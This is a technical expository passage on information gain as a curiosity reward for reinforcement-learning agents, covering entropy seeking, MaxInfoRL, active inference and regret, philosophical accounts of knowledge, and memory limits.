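An agent rewarded for surprise can keep tossing a coin indefinitely, and one rewarded for control can keep flipping a switch, even when there is nothing left to learn from either. Rewarding novelty based on visit counts is closer to rewarding information gain. In a finite world where the agent learns about each state-action pair separately, the expected information gain is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The two rewards differ when one observation also teaches the agent about other places. If a hundred doors all work the same way, the agent can learn about the rest by opening a few, but a count-based reward is still as high for each unopened door as if the agent knew nothing about it.

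### Entropy seeking and information seeking

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or reward and aims only to explore its world optimally. The theory had a flaw: the agent sought surprise rather than information, because it preferred observations to which its overall prediction gave a low probability. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced this goal with expected information gain.

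The earlier split of a coin toss into ignorance and chance also shows how the two goals are related:

H(O | ha) = I(O; Θ | ha) + Σ p(θ | h) × H(O | ha, θ)

The 2011 agent maximises the left side, and the 2013 agent maximises the first term on the right. The last term is the part due to noise. The same equation holds for a whole plan if O stands for the full sequence of observations. If every environment in the model class is deterministic, θ and the actions fix every observation, so the noise term is zero and the two agents rank all plans identically. The two goals can differ if the true environment is deterministic but the agent still assigns some probability to noisy ones.

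Suppose the hall with the door to the dial has a screen that shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step, and the agent knows this. Each look at the screen has an entropy of 4 bits. Going through the door and reading the dial takes two steps and yields 3 bits of entropy, while two looks at the screen yield 8. The entropy-seeking agent therefore never leaves the hall, however far ahead it plans. The information-seeking agent expects to gain no information from the screen and 3 bits from the dial.

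Orseau acknowledged the problem in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both this agent and the newer one are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of their actions approaches the best achievable. For noisy environments, Orseau and colleagues proved that the newer agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

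In toy experiments, Orseau and colleagues also found that their agent behaved as expected. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter released AIXIjs, a program that runs both kinds of agent in small grids. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. The knowledge-seeking agents use the same models and planning method as a reward-maximising agent and differ only in what they value. One demonstration adds a tile that produces random observations. The two entropy-seeking agents fixate on it and fail to explore, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the grid normally.

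The demonstration confirms the calculation under favourable conditions, because the designers choose what the agent is uncertain about. Even a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to list, so Aslanides and colleagues gave the agents one of two simpler models. In one, the agent knows everything except where the sources of reward are, and in the other, it learns about each tile separately.

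Entropy seeking can fail even without noisy observations. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two equally likely environments, ν₁ and ν₂, which may stop at any step. If they continue, they produce a fixed observation:

| Action | Result in ν₁ | Result in ν₂ | Entropy-seeking value | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 with probability 0.1 | 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.432 | 0.1 bits |
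| β | 0 with probability 0.5 | 0 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Only α lets the agent tell the environments apart. The agent gives each of α's two possible results a probability of 0.05, so the entropy-seeking value of α is 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or 0.432. The value of β is 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5, so the agent prefers β even though it learns nothing from it.

The values are misleading because the formula leaves out the case where the environment stops, so the probabilities do not add up to one. Counting the stop as another observation makes the values worse, with 0.57 bits for α and 1 bit for β, because a random stop is itself a kind of noise. If the agent considers only the cases where the environment continues, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0 bits. The example matters to the theory because Solomonoff's prior, which covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs,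 also has probabilities that can sum to less than one.

### A reward that fades

Sun and colleagues' bound of (S − 1) / 2n implies that, in a finite world, the expected gain from an action tends to zero as the action is repeated. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for continuous worlds where the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. If the prior gives enough probability to functions close to the true one, the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate, and the expected gain from another transition tends to zero. Prediction error need not tend to zero, because even a perfect model has an average squared error equal to the variance of the noise.

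The reward fades more slowly when the function is harder to learn. For one standard kind of prior, the paper derives a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. With α = 2, halving the reward takes about 8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 128 times as much in ten.

The paper then tests the rewards in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version the noise is the same everywhere, and in the other it is stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As a random policy collected data, estimated information gain fell towards zero in both versions, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values.

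The next experiment used the rewards to plan 100 steps ahead. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal within 1,000 steps:

| Reward | Noise varies | Noise constant |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 18 | 17 |
| Predictive entropy | 8 | 10 |

If the noise is the same everywhere, entropy equals information gain plus a constant, so an exact planner would rank plans of equal length identically by either measure. The difference between 17 and 10 in the second column must therefore come from estimating the rewards and learning a policy from them, and some of the difference in the first column may have the same cause. Planning also mattered. With constant noise, an agent that received the same information-gain reward only after acting had the lowest possible average score, as did an agent that acted at random.

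### Control instead of knowledge

*From Curiosity to Competence* compares information gain with novelty and empowerment in a grid that contains randomness and danger. The agent starts in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava, and falling into lava ends the episode. It can reach a larger area by a shortcut across slippery ice or by a longer, more reliable route. The simpler of the paper's two agents knows its position and direction and counts how often each action has led to each result. Its information reward is Little and Sommer's predicted information gain, the expected change in the agent's predictions.

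Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the agent that sought only information discovered the most states, but it often slipped from the ice into lava. The agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started, never died and discovered almost nothing.

*From Curiosity to Competence* attributes the deaths to the agent's failure to recognise that the randomness of the ice is irreducible. The formula suggests a slightly different explanation. An action on ordinary floor always has the same result, so the agent can learn it in a few tries. On ice the agent has to estimate probabilities, and each visit still improves the estimates a little. The reward from ice falls, but after a while there is little else left to learn. Dying also does little harm to this agent's learning, because it starts again with its knowledge intact. An agent with only one life would lose everything it could have learned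 later, and Orseau and colleagues report that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than the others. But information theory doesn't make a bit of empowerment worth a bit of information gain, even though both are measured in bits. Adding empowerment to the reward gives the agent a preference for control, so it no longer aims only to learn.

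### Estimating the gain in a neural network

When an agent models its world with a neural network, Θ is the network's weights, which may number in the millions. Computing an exact posterior over them is infeasible, so the agent has to estimate its information gain.

One approach is variational. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as one in which every weight varies independently, and the agent finds the member closest to the true posterior. The reward is the divergence between the distributions fitted before and after a new observation. VIME, a neural-network method, works this way. The agent has to refit the distribution after every transition, and it learns the gain only after it has acted. Because the reward measures how far the approximation has moved, it can reflect the fitting procedure as well as the evidence.

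A cheaper approach is to train several networks separately and treat them as samples from the posterior. If p_m is the prediction of network m, and there are M networks, the estimate is

expected information gain ≈ H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. If two networks both predict a fair coin toss, the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one gives heads probability 1 and the other gives tails probability 1, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. So when the networks are all uncertain about the next observation but predict the same probabilities, the agent has no reason to look.

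The estimate fails when the networks make the same mistake. They share a design and much of their data, so they may agree on a wrong prediction about a place, and the agent will then ignore it. They may also continue to disagree about something random because their training has not converged. The estimated gain from M networks can never exceed log₂ M bits, so with five networks the estimate for the dial is at most 2.3 of its 3 bits.

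A small ensemble may be good enough in place of a full posterior. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a chain of 50 states with the large reward at the far end, planners with full Gaussian-process posteriors did only marginally better than one with an ensemble.

A more serious error is to measure information about the wrong thing. The second agent in *From Curiosity to Competence* uses Dreamer, a system that learns a compressed description of its surroundings from images. The agent predicts the next compressed state, then corrects its prediction when it sees the next image. Its "information gain" reward is the size of this correction. But the correction measures information about the current state of the world, and random events supply that indefinitely, like the throws of the die in the first section.

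In worlds with randomly moving walls, the agent accordingly fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. The paper concludes that information gain often confuses reducible and irreducible uncertainty in practice. But the result is better evidence against this particular estimate than against information gain itself, since information gain about Θ would decline as the agent learned how the walls move. In tests on new layouts, agents trained with novelty or this information reward did best in deterministic worlds, and agents trained with empowerment did best in random ones. Combining the information reward with empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

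### MaxInfoRL, step by step

*MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) shows how to add an estimate of information gain to a large reinforcement learning system. Its agents also have a task, so the method must set the weight of information gain relative to task reward.

The agent first trains an ensemble to predict the next state and the reward. Let σ_j be the spread of the networks' predictions for quantity j, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The information bonus for taking action a in state s is

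I_u(s, a) = Σ log(1 + σ_j² / σ²)

where the sum runs over all the predicted quantities. This is an upper bound on the expected information gain. If the networks disagree by as much as the noise, a quantity contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats. If they disagree by a tenth as much, it contributes 0.01. Noise alone earns nothing, and it even reduces the bonus, because a single noisy observation says little about the function beneath the noise.

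The agent then chooses a policy π that maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I_u(s, a)

Here Q is the long-run value of the action. The second term rewards the agent for varying its actions, as several standard algorithms do, and the third rewards it for choosing informative ones. The method reduces to the standard algorithm when α₂ = 0.

The agent adjusts the weight α₂ automatically, using a second policy that slowly tracks the current one. If the current policy's expected information gain is lower than the slower policy's, α₂ rises, and if it is higher, α₂ falls. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how many nats of information an unfamiliar task should offer.

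Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. It matched or beat the best competitor on almost all of them, though it was slightly slower to learn to keep a humanoid robot standing, which requires little exploration. The differences were clearest when they added a penalty for large movements to three tasks. Under that penalty, agents that use standard exploration tend to learn not to move at all. One competitor, which also tuned its own curiosity weight, quickly reduced it to zero and became too greedy. In one of the tasks, swinging up a pendulum, the new method effectively succeeded within 10,000 steps.

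The method requires an ensemble used only to calculate the bonus. It also treats the bonus as an ordinary reward, although the bonus changes as the agent gathers data. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the learning procedure converges for a given bonus. Their proof that average losses vanish over time covers only a simplified problem in which actions do not change the agent's situation.

### Curiosity and preference in one objective

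Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, offers a different way to combine curiosity with a task. An agent scores a plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

G = −E[log p̃(O)] − I(X; O)

The distribution p̃ gives high probability to the observations that the agent prefers, and X is the hidden state of the world. The first term falls if the plan is likely to bring preferred observations, and the second falls if the plan is likely to be informative. If the agent also has to learn Θ, a further term rewards information about Θ. If the agent has no preferences, p̃ is uniform, so the first term is constant and the agent seeks only information.

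The theory is attractive because it is meant to explain all of this with a single principle. In this theory, perception and learning minimise variational free energy, which measures how badly a model and a set of beliefs account for what the agent has observed. If planning minimises the same quantity for future observations, the agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Beren Millidge and colleagues challenged that step, arguing that the natural extension of free energy to the future discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals this extension minus the expected information gain about the hidden state. On their account, active inference agents are curious because this information gain is part of the definition, not because curiosity follows from minimising free energy.

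*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) keeps ordinary free energy but adds "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. Minimising free energy in the enlarged model then means minimising the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves that a second correction, in addition to the epistemic priors, is necessary to turn this inference into a choice of policy. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions that left out either correction. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to unknown parameters.

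These results show that one kind of inference can handle perception, learning and curious planning. They explain less convincingly why an agent should be curious. The last of the three papers includes priors proportional to the exponential of an information gain, so the agent's model treats informative events as more probable. The designer still has to build in the value placed on information, through the prior instead of the objective.

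The information gained from a coin toss also depends on how the model represents the coin. A toss gives 1 bit if the model treats each face as a hidden state, but 0 bits if it treats the faces as noisy readings of a single unchanging state. Two designers who agree on all the probabilities can therefore build agents that react differently to a noisy screen.

### How much should a nat be worth?

In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (October 2026), Kandemir and Çelikok asked when information gain helps an agent that also has a reward to collect. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment and acts optimally. Their agents act for K episodes in a finite world. Their baseline is Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that adds to each action's estimated value an allowance for how far the estimate may be too low.

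They found that information gain falls too fast to serve as such an allowance. After n tries, the expected gain from another try is roughly proportional to 1/n, while the typical error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√n. For the coin, after 100 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the next toss has an expected gain of 0.007 bits, and the typical error in the estimated bias is 0.05. After 10,000 tosses, the gain is 100 times smaller but the error is only 10 times smaller.

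An agent that is unlucky in its first few tries of the best action may therefore underestimate that action, lose its curiosity about it and never choose it again. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for any fixed weight on information gain, there is a world with four states and two actions in which this happens with probability at least 1/24. Regret then grows in proportion to K. The theorem applies to agents that always take the action with the highest score. MaxInfoRL's bonus also shrinks with the square of the disagreement, but its weight changes and its choices are partly random, so the theorem does not cover it.

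The usual active inference agent does no better. It chooses its actions partly at random and never stops making mistakes. In a random world, its reward for information about the hidden state never fades, which causes further losses. The resulting regret grows in proportion to K even if the agent knows the true transition probabilities and rewards.

The remedy is to take the square root of the information gain about Θ. By Pinsker's inequality, if two beliefs differ by a divergence of D nats, their averages of any bounded quantity differ by at most that quantity's range times √(D/2). Kandemir and Çelikok multiply the square root by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. The resulting agent's regret grows only as √K. For a fixed reward, though, their guarantee is weaker than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, which requires only the uncertainty about a particular value.

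Information gain has an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI when an adversary chooses each episode's goal after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to K, because its allowances suit goals chosen without knowledge of the data. The calibrated information-seeking agent keeps its √K rate because its uncertainty about the world does not depend on the goal. An older method, which bounds the error in all the transition probabilities at once, provides the same protection.

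This regret does not concern a pure learner, which has no reward to lose, but a final result in the paper does. An active inference agent that is learning how hidden states produce observations can prefer an inferior action because it leads to many different observations, and the agent gains real information about Θ by taking it. Its regret is proportional to K if the number of possible observations is more than about twice the number of episodes.

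Suppose that a screen can show a million pictures and that an agent starts with a uniform prior over their probabilities. By the formula for finite worlds, the agent expects to gain 0.61 bits of information from its first look, and still expects 0.61 bits from the next look after seeing a thousand different pictures. An information-seeking agent loses interest in a noisy screen only as it learns the distribution of the pictures, which can take longer than its lifetime if its prior treats every picture separately.

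## When does information gained count as knowledge?

Information gain measures how far an agent's belief has moved, but whether the agent knows something also depends on where the belief ends up and what the agent can do with it. For example, an agent watching the million-picture screen gains information about Θ with every look, yet after a lifetime it may be hardly any better at predicting the next picture.

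### Five meanings of knowing

"Knowledge" could mean any of five things, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Candidate | Requirement | What a high expected information gain secures |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | The posterior differs from the prior | The agent expects a change, and any positive gain is one |
| Concentrated posterior | A few values of θ have nearly all the probability | Entropy falls by the expected gain, on the agent's own average |
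| Concentration on the truth | The true value is among them | Progress on average, if the prior is right |
| Correct predictions about untried actions | The agent can tell what would happen if it did something else | Only as much as the evidence and a correct model class allow |
| Usable information | The agent can act on what it has correctly learned | Nothing, because the measure ignores the work of using it |

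Even a high gain can leave a lot of uncertainty. Reading the eight-number dial gives the agent 3 bits and tells it the exact number. If the dial had a million positions and a glance showed only which eighth of the circle the pointer was in, the agent would also gain 3 bits, but 125,000 positions would remain possible.

### The average is the agent's own

The formula for expected information gain weights each possible observation by the probability the agent assigns it, p(o | ha). The true environment does not appear in the formula, so an agent with a bad model can calculate its expected gain correctly and still be wrong about what it will learn.

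The formula for expected information gain can be rearranged as the average of log (p(θ | hao) / p(θ | h)), with θ drawn from the agent's current belief and o from the prediction for that θ. This average is the expected rise in the log probability that the agent assigns to the true value, provided that the true value is a random draw from the agent's current belief.

For a particular truth, the agent's information gain can differ from the rise in log density at that truth. After the first toss of the coin of unknown bias, the information gain is 0.28 bits whichever way the coin lands. If the coin is in fact fair, the density at the true bias is 1 both before and after the toss, so the agent's belief has changed without assigning more density to the truth. If the coin lands heads three quarters of the time, the log density at the truth rises by 0.19 bits on average, and if it has two heads,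 by 1 bit. Averaged over all the biases, the rise is 0.28 bits.

If the model class contains the true θ, an observation changes the log probability the agent assigns to it by KL(p(o | ha, θ) ‖ p(o | ha)) on average, which is never negative. A single unlucky observation can still lower that probability, and certainty in the limit requires further conditions. If the truth is outside the model class, there is no true θ for the belief to move towards.

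### Confident and wrong

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B. Each button turns on either a green light or a red light, and always the same one. The designer has assumed that the two buttons differ, so the agent's model class contains just two environments, equally likely at the start. In one, A turns on green and B turns on red, and in the other the reverse is true. In reality, both buttons turn on green.

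Pressing either button has an expected information gain of 1 bit. The agent presses A, sees green and gains 1 bit, the most it could gain. Every prediction it has tested was correct, and it is now certain that B is red. It calculates that it would learn nothing more from pressing either button, so it has no reason to do so. It can go on to study other things with this false belief, which a single press of B would refute.

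If the agent did press B, it would see something that every environment in its model class rules out, and Bayes' rule would require it to divide by zero. The designer can prevent this by giving a small prior probability to the two environments where the buttons match. If their total probability were 1%, the agent would still have a 1% doubt about B after pressing A. Pressing B would then have an expected gain of 0.08 bits, and an agent with no action of higher expected gain would press it and discover the truth.

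An agent can also remain wrong after seeing plenty of data. Suppose its model class has only two coins, which land heads 25% and 75% of the time, while the real coin lands heads 55% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If the odds start even, 55 heads and 45 tails bring them to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The agent has then gained almost all of the one bit available, but it expects heads with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.55. Another toss has an expected gain of only about 0.00001 bits, so the agent will choose almost any other option over tossing the coin again.

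A statistician would notice that the second coin has only about a 1 in 90,000 chance of producing so few heads in 100 tosses. Bayes' rule makes no use of this, because it only compares the coins in the model class with each other. If the real coin were fair, neither candidate would be closer to the truth, but the agent would probably become confident in one of them anyway. After 100 tosses, there would be a 76% chance that the odds were at least 81 to 1 in favour of one coin or the other.

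### Learning a claim and knowing the world

Many philosophers have defined knowledge as justified true belief. Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*, turn this definition into mathematics. They start with a set of possible worlds, one of which, x₀, is the true one. A proposition is true in some set T of these worlds. An agent with data has beliefs P, and an ignorant person without the data has beliefs P₀. The "active information" about the proposition is

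I⁺(T) = log P(T) − log P₀(T)

The paper then distinguishes learning from acquiring knowledge:

- The agent has learned about a true proposition if I⁺(T) is positive, and about a false one if it is negative. Learning is full if the agent gives a true proposition probability 1 or a false one probability 0.
- The agent has acquired knowledge if it has learned about the proposition and two further conditions hold. Its beliefs must not exclude the true world. They must also give every neighbourhood of the true world, however small or large, at least as much probability as the ignorant person does, and some neighbourhood more. Knowledge is full if all the probability is on x₀.

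By these definitions, the agent with the two buttons has fully learned that A is green, but it has not acquired knowledge, because it has excluded the actual world, where both buttons are green.

An agent's beliefs can also move closer to the true world while its probability for a true proposition falls. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues credit a reviewer with an example in which the worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1, the true number is 0.6, and the proposition is that the number is in the range from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that spreads its belief evenly between 0.59 and 0.79 is much closer to the true world than one that knows nothing, but its probability for the proposition has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05.

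In their main result, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues prove that full knowledge about d possible worlds requires at least log₂ d yes-or-no features, rounded up to a whole number. With fewer, there is always some world that the agent could not single out if it were the true one, whatever the features are and however much data the agent has about them. Suppose a person lives in one of several cities, and the agent's data show only whether the city is in the north. If it is, the agent can become certain of that, but if there are ten northern cities that it initially considered equally likely, it can never give the right one a probability above 1/10. Identifying one of a thousand cities takes at least ten features, since nine can divide them into at most 512 groups.

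The same limit applies to an agent that seeks information. If there are 16 equally likely cities, half of them northern, and the agent can only ask whether the city is in the north, it gains 1 of the 4 bits it lacks and then expects to gain nothing more. An expected gain of zero means that, according to the agent's model, none of its actions will give it more information. The agent may still be far from knowing which world it is in.

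Some of the paper's other limits come from its rule for forming beliefs. Instead of using Bayes' rule, the agent adopts the belief closest to its prior that matches the average value of each feature in the data. If the only feature of a coin is its bias, then even after endless tosses the belief has the right average but doesn't narrow to the true bias, unless that bias is 0 or 1. Adding the square of the bias as a second feature lets the belief narrow to the true value. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't need the second feature, because its posterior for the bias narrows as the tosses accumulate.

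The definition also requires less than philosophers usually mean by "justified", because it compares the agent's beliefs with the true world and ignores how the agent reached them. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock could satisfy all the conditions. Beliefs that are justified but true only by luck are called Gettier cases, and they have been the main difficulty for the traditional definition of knowledge. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) examines a proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who adapted the mathematical theory of communication and treated knowledge as belief that rests on information.

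### Does curiosity aim at truth?

Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, defends the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and that knowledge is a "factive" mental state, meaning that a creature can know only what is true. On this view, a confident mistake would not give a curious creature what it wanted, even if it felt the same as success.

Nagel's main opponent is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that animals such as bees can be curious without any concept of knowledge. In his account, curiosity is directed at a question, such as where the hive is, and ends when the animal forms a belief that answers it. Nagel objects that false answers, and answers that are right by coincidence, fit the question just as well. She argues that curiosity aimed only at belief would make animals decisive but not accurate, and that it is hard to see why evolution would favour that. She allows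 that Carruthers could reply that natural selection may already have ensured that examining things usually makes beliefs about them more accurate.

Nagel's own account separates the aim from the signal that guides the animal towards it. Animals learn when events violate their expectations, so an appetite for surprise leads them to knowledge even if they cannot think about knowledge. By surprise she means a violated expectation, not −log p. She counts television static as unsurprising because viewers have no particular expectations about the next pattern. When psychologists write that the brain detects its own level of knowledge, she takes them to mean that it detects markers of knowledge.

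Information gain is a marker in this sense. The agent computes it entirely from its own beliefs, and the agent with the two buttons receives the full reward for partly false beliefs about the machine. Evolution has had a long time to make the marker reliable in animals, but in an artificial agent its reliability depends on the designer's choice of prior and model class.

There is good evidence that humans and other animals seek information for its own sake. Nagel describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, who left people alone for four minutes with trick pens. Red stickers marked pens that always gave a shock when clicked, green stickers marked safe ones, and yellow stickers marked pens that might or might not give a shock. On average, people clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red. Monkeys in another study gave up juice to learn about chance outcomes, even though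 they could not use the information, and they gave up more when the outcome was more uncertain.

These studies cannot decide between Nagel and Carruthers, since neither tested how curiosity responds to a false answer. An experiment to separate the two views would have to give creatures a convincing false answer and test whether it satisfied their curiosity. The distinction still matters for designing an agent, whatever animals want, because a designer who wants knowledge but rewards information gain is relying on the model to ensure that gaining information produces knowledge.

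### Information that is present but useless

Suppose the dial's number is replaced by a screen showing the product of two 300-digit prime numbers, and Θ is the smaller of the two. Only one value of Θ fits that product, so a single look gives the agent all the information there is about Θ. But if the agent has no time to factor the product, it still cannot give the first digit of Θ. The formula assumes that the agent has the posterior as soon as it sees the evidence, so working out what the evidence implies adds nothing to the information gain.

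Alex Flint wrote a series about this gap on the online forum LessWrong, *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021). His question is what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in some region of a closed system. He wants an answer that would let people inspect a machine without trusting what it reports about itself, and find out, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner has built up a detailed understanding of the people it lives with. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), lists four definitions and a counterexample to each:

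| Knowledge accumulates when ... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| a region comes to resemble its surroundings | A map in computer memory looks nothing like the land |
| its mutual information with its surroundings grows | A rock orbiting the Earth |
| the same holds for a system's stable, high-level states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer | A computer that records everything and models nothing |
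| an entity's actions become more finely tuned to its surroundings | A ship that maps a coast and sinks before anyone uses the map |

Light from the Earth constantly strikes the rock and leaves tiny traces on its surface. In principle the traces carry an enormous amount of information about human affairs, but it would be odd to say the rock knows about them. The third definition excludes the rock by counting only states such as the contents of memory cells, which follow predictable rules of their own. It still ranks the recording computer above a person who has forgotten the details but understands what happened. No definition based on mutual information alone can reverse that ranking, because processing data never increases the information they contain about the outside world, so a model made from a recording has at most as much information as the recording.

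The fourth definition, from *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021), measures knowledge by its effect on action, using a test that "kidnaps" an agent. For example, a go-kart watches a right-hand bend and plans its turn, but at the last moment the bend is replaced with a left-hand one. The go-kart will do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend all along, and the size of the loss measures how much it had learned about the bend. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall loses nothing, even if it carries a recorder full of data. The test gives the intuitive answer for both go-karts but fails for the ship, whose map affects nobody's actions and still seems to contain knowledge.

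A pure learner is like the ship in some ways, since it gathers information but has no other goal to use it for. What it has learned still affects what it does next, if only by leading it to skip some observations, as when an agent that has read the dial does not read it again.

In the comments on Flint's opening post, duck_master defended mutual information as an account of knowledge, arguing that the rock contains the knowledge when considered atom by atom but not when considered as an ordinary object, because that description leaves out the traces. Another reader, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master answered that it is absent when the object has no relationship to the fact in question. Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready for action. A vacuum cleaner with hours of video of its owners would worry him less than one with a working model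 of human psychology, even if the video contained everything needed to build that model.

The readers then tried to define this readiness. duck_master suggested that the information must be in a simple enough form, and Flint answered that notches recording the moon's path on a piece of wood are simpler than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics but much less useful. Chloe Thompson proposed measuring how much an object shortens the shortest program that produces the fact in question, then noticed that this ignores the program's running time. Running time matters for the prime numbers because a short program can find the factors if it has unlimited time. Chris_Leong doubted that any definition could be independent of a goal.

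A comment by johnswentworth on the go-kart post comes closest to a measurable criterion. He imagines a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If the smith can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them the same way. In his account, information is usable to the extent that it lets an agent do different things in different worlds. By that standard, an agent that can't factor the product of the two primes can't use it, but it can use the reading on the dial. Charlie Steiner's explanation of the sunken map is compatible with this account. He suggested that people call the map knowledge because they expect maps to be readable by someone.

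None of these discussions produced a definition that works in all the cases. High mutual information between an agent's memory and Θ is already hard to guarantee when the memory is small, and the discussions do establish that it would not by itself show that the agent could use what the memory contains.

### From successful action back to information

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that to collect the most reward possible in an environment with n states and m actions, a policy must carry exactly n log₂ m bits of information about that environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, as in Little and Sommer's Dense Worlds, that is 20 bits.

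A policy assigns one action to each state, so with m actions and n states there are mⁿ policies. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of their chosen actions in each state where they differ. The first policy in the old environment then behaves exactly like the second in the new one. The swap preserves volume in the space of environments, so each policy is optimal in an equally large share of that space. Ties take up no volume. This is because the difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function, which must be zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where it is not zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of their original volume, which is a gain of log mⁿ = n log m.

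The result depends on several assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
- The observer's prior is uniform over all transition probabilities, or at least symmetric between the actions.
- The policy is exactly optimal, always does the same thing in the same state and has no memory.
- The reward depends only on the state, and at least two states have different rewards.

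The agent may add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, discount them, or average them over infinitely many steps. If it plans for just one step, every state must also be a possible starting point.

A reward that is almost the same in every state requires as many bits as one that varies greatly, because the policy must be exactly optimal in both cases. The number of bits depends heavily on the prior. If the observer already knows the environment, the optimal policy conveys nothing new. In a maze where "left" usually means left, the actions are not interchangeable in advance, so the theorem does not apply.

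A simple way to see the result is that writing the policy down also takes n log m bits, since it is one choice out of m for each of n states. Under the symmetric prior, no part of that list is predictable beforehand. The list gives the best action in each state for one particular reward, but not the probabilities that make it best, so an agent could follow it without any understanding and without being able to predict the result of any action. The observer who extracts the 20 bits must also know the reward and that the policy is optimal.

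An agent that can do more must have more information about its environment. Harwood and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group on agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. If such an agent does well enough across a suitable class of goals, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability of every transition in the environment, including those that follow actions that would be foolish for any single goal.

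## What can an agent with a fixed memory be guaranteed to know?

The agents in the earlier sections keep everything they have learned about Θ from their observations, however much memory that takes. A fixed memory has only m possible states, so different histories must eventually leave it in the same state, and from then on the agent can't tell those histories apart.

### Retained information at a stated time

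Let M_t be the state of the memory after t steps. The agent chooses each action by looking only at its memory, and an update rule then turns the old memory state, the action and the observation into a new state. The retained information at a final time T is

R_T = I(Θ; M_T)

It cannot exceed the information in the history, h_T. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and the proof takes two lines. The information that history and memory jointly carry about Θ can be split up in either order:

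I(Θ; h_T, M_T) = I(Θ; h_T) + I(Θ; M_T | h_T)

I(Θ; h_T, M_T) = I(Θ; M_T) + I(Θ; h_T | M_T)

The agent computes its memory state from the history, perhaps also using random numbers independent of Θ. Given the history, the memory provides no further information about Θ, so the last term of the first line is zero. Therefore R_T = I(Θ; h_T) − I(Θ; h_T | M_T), and the subtracted term is never negative.

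Retained information also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of memory states, because

R_T = H(M_T) − H(M_T | Θ) ≤ H(M_T) ≤ log m

An eight-state memory can store the number on the dial exactly, so it retains 3 bits, the most that either bound allows. After one toss of the coin of unknown bias, a memory of any size can retain at most 0.28 bits, because the toss provides no more. After a thousand tosses, a two-state memory can retain at most 1 bit, which is its capacity.

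### Planning what to look at and what to keep

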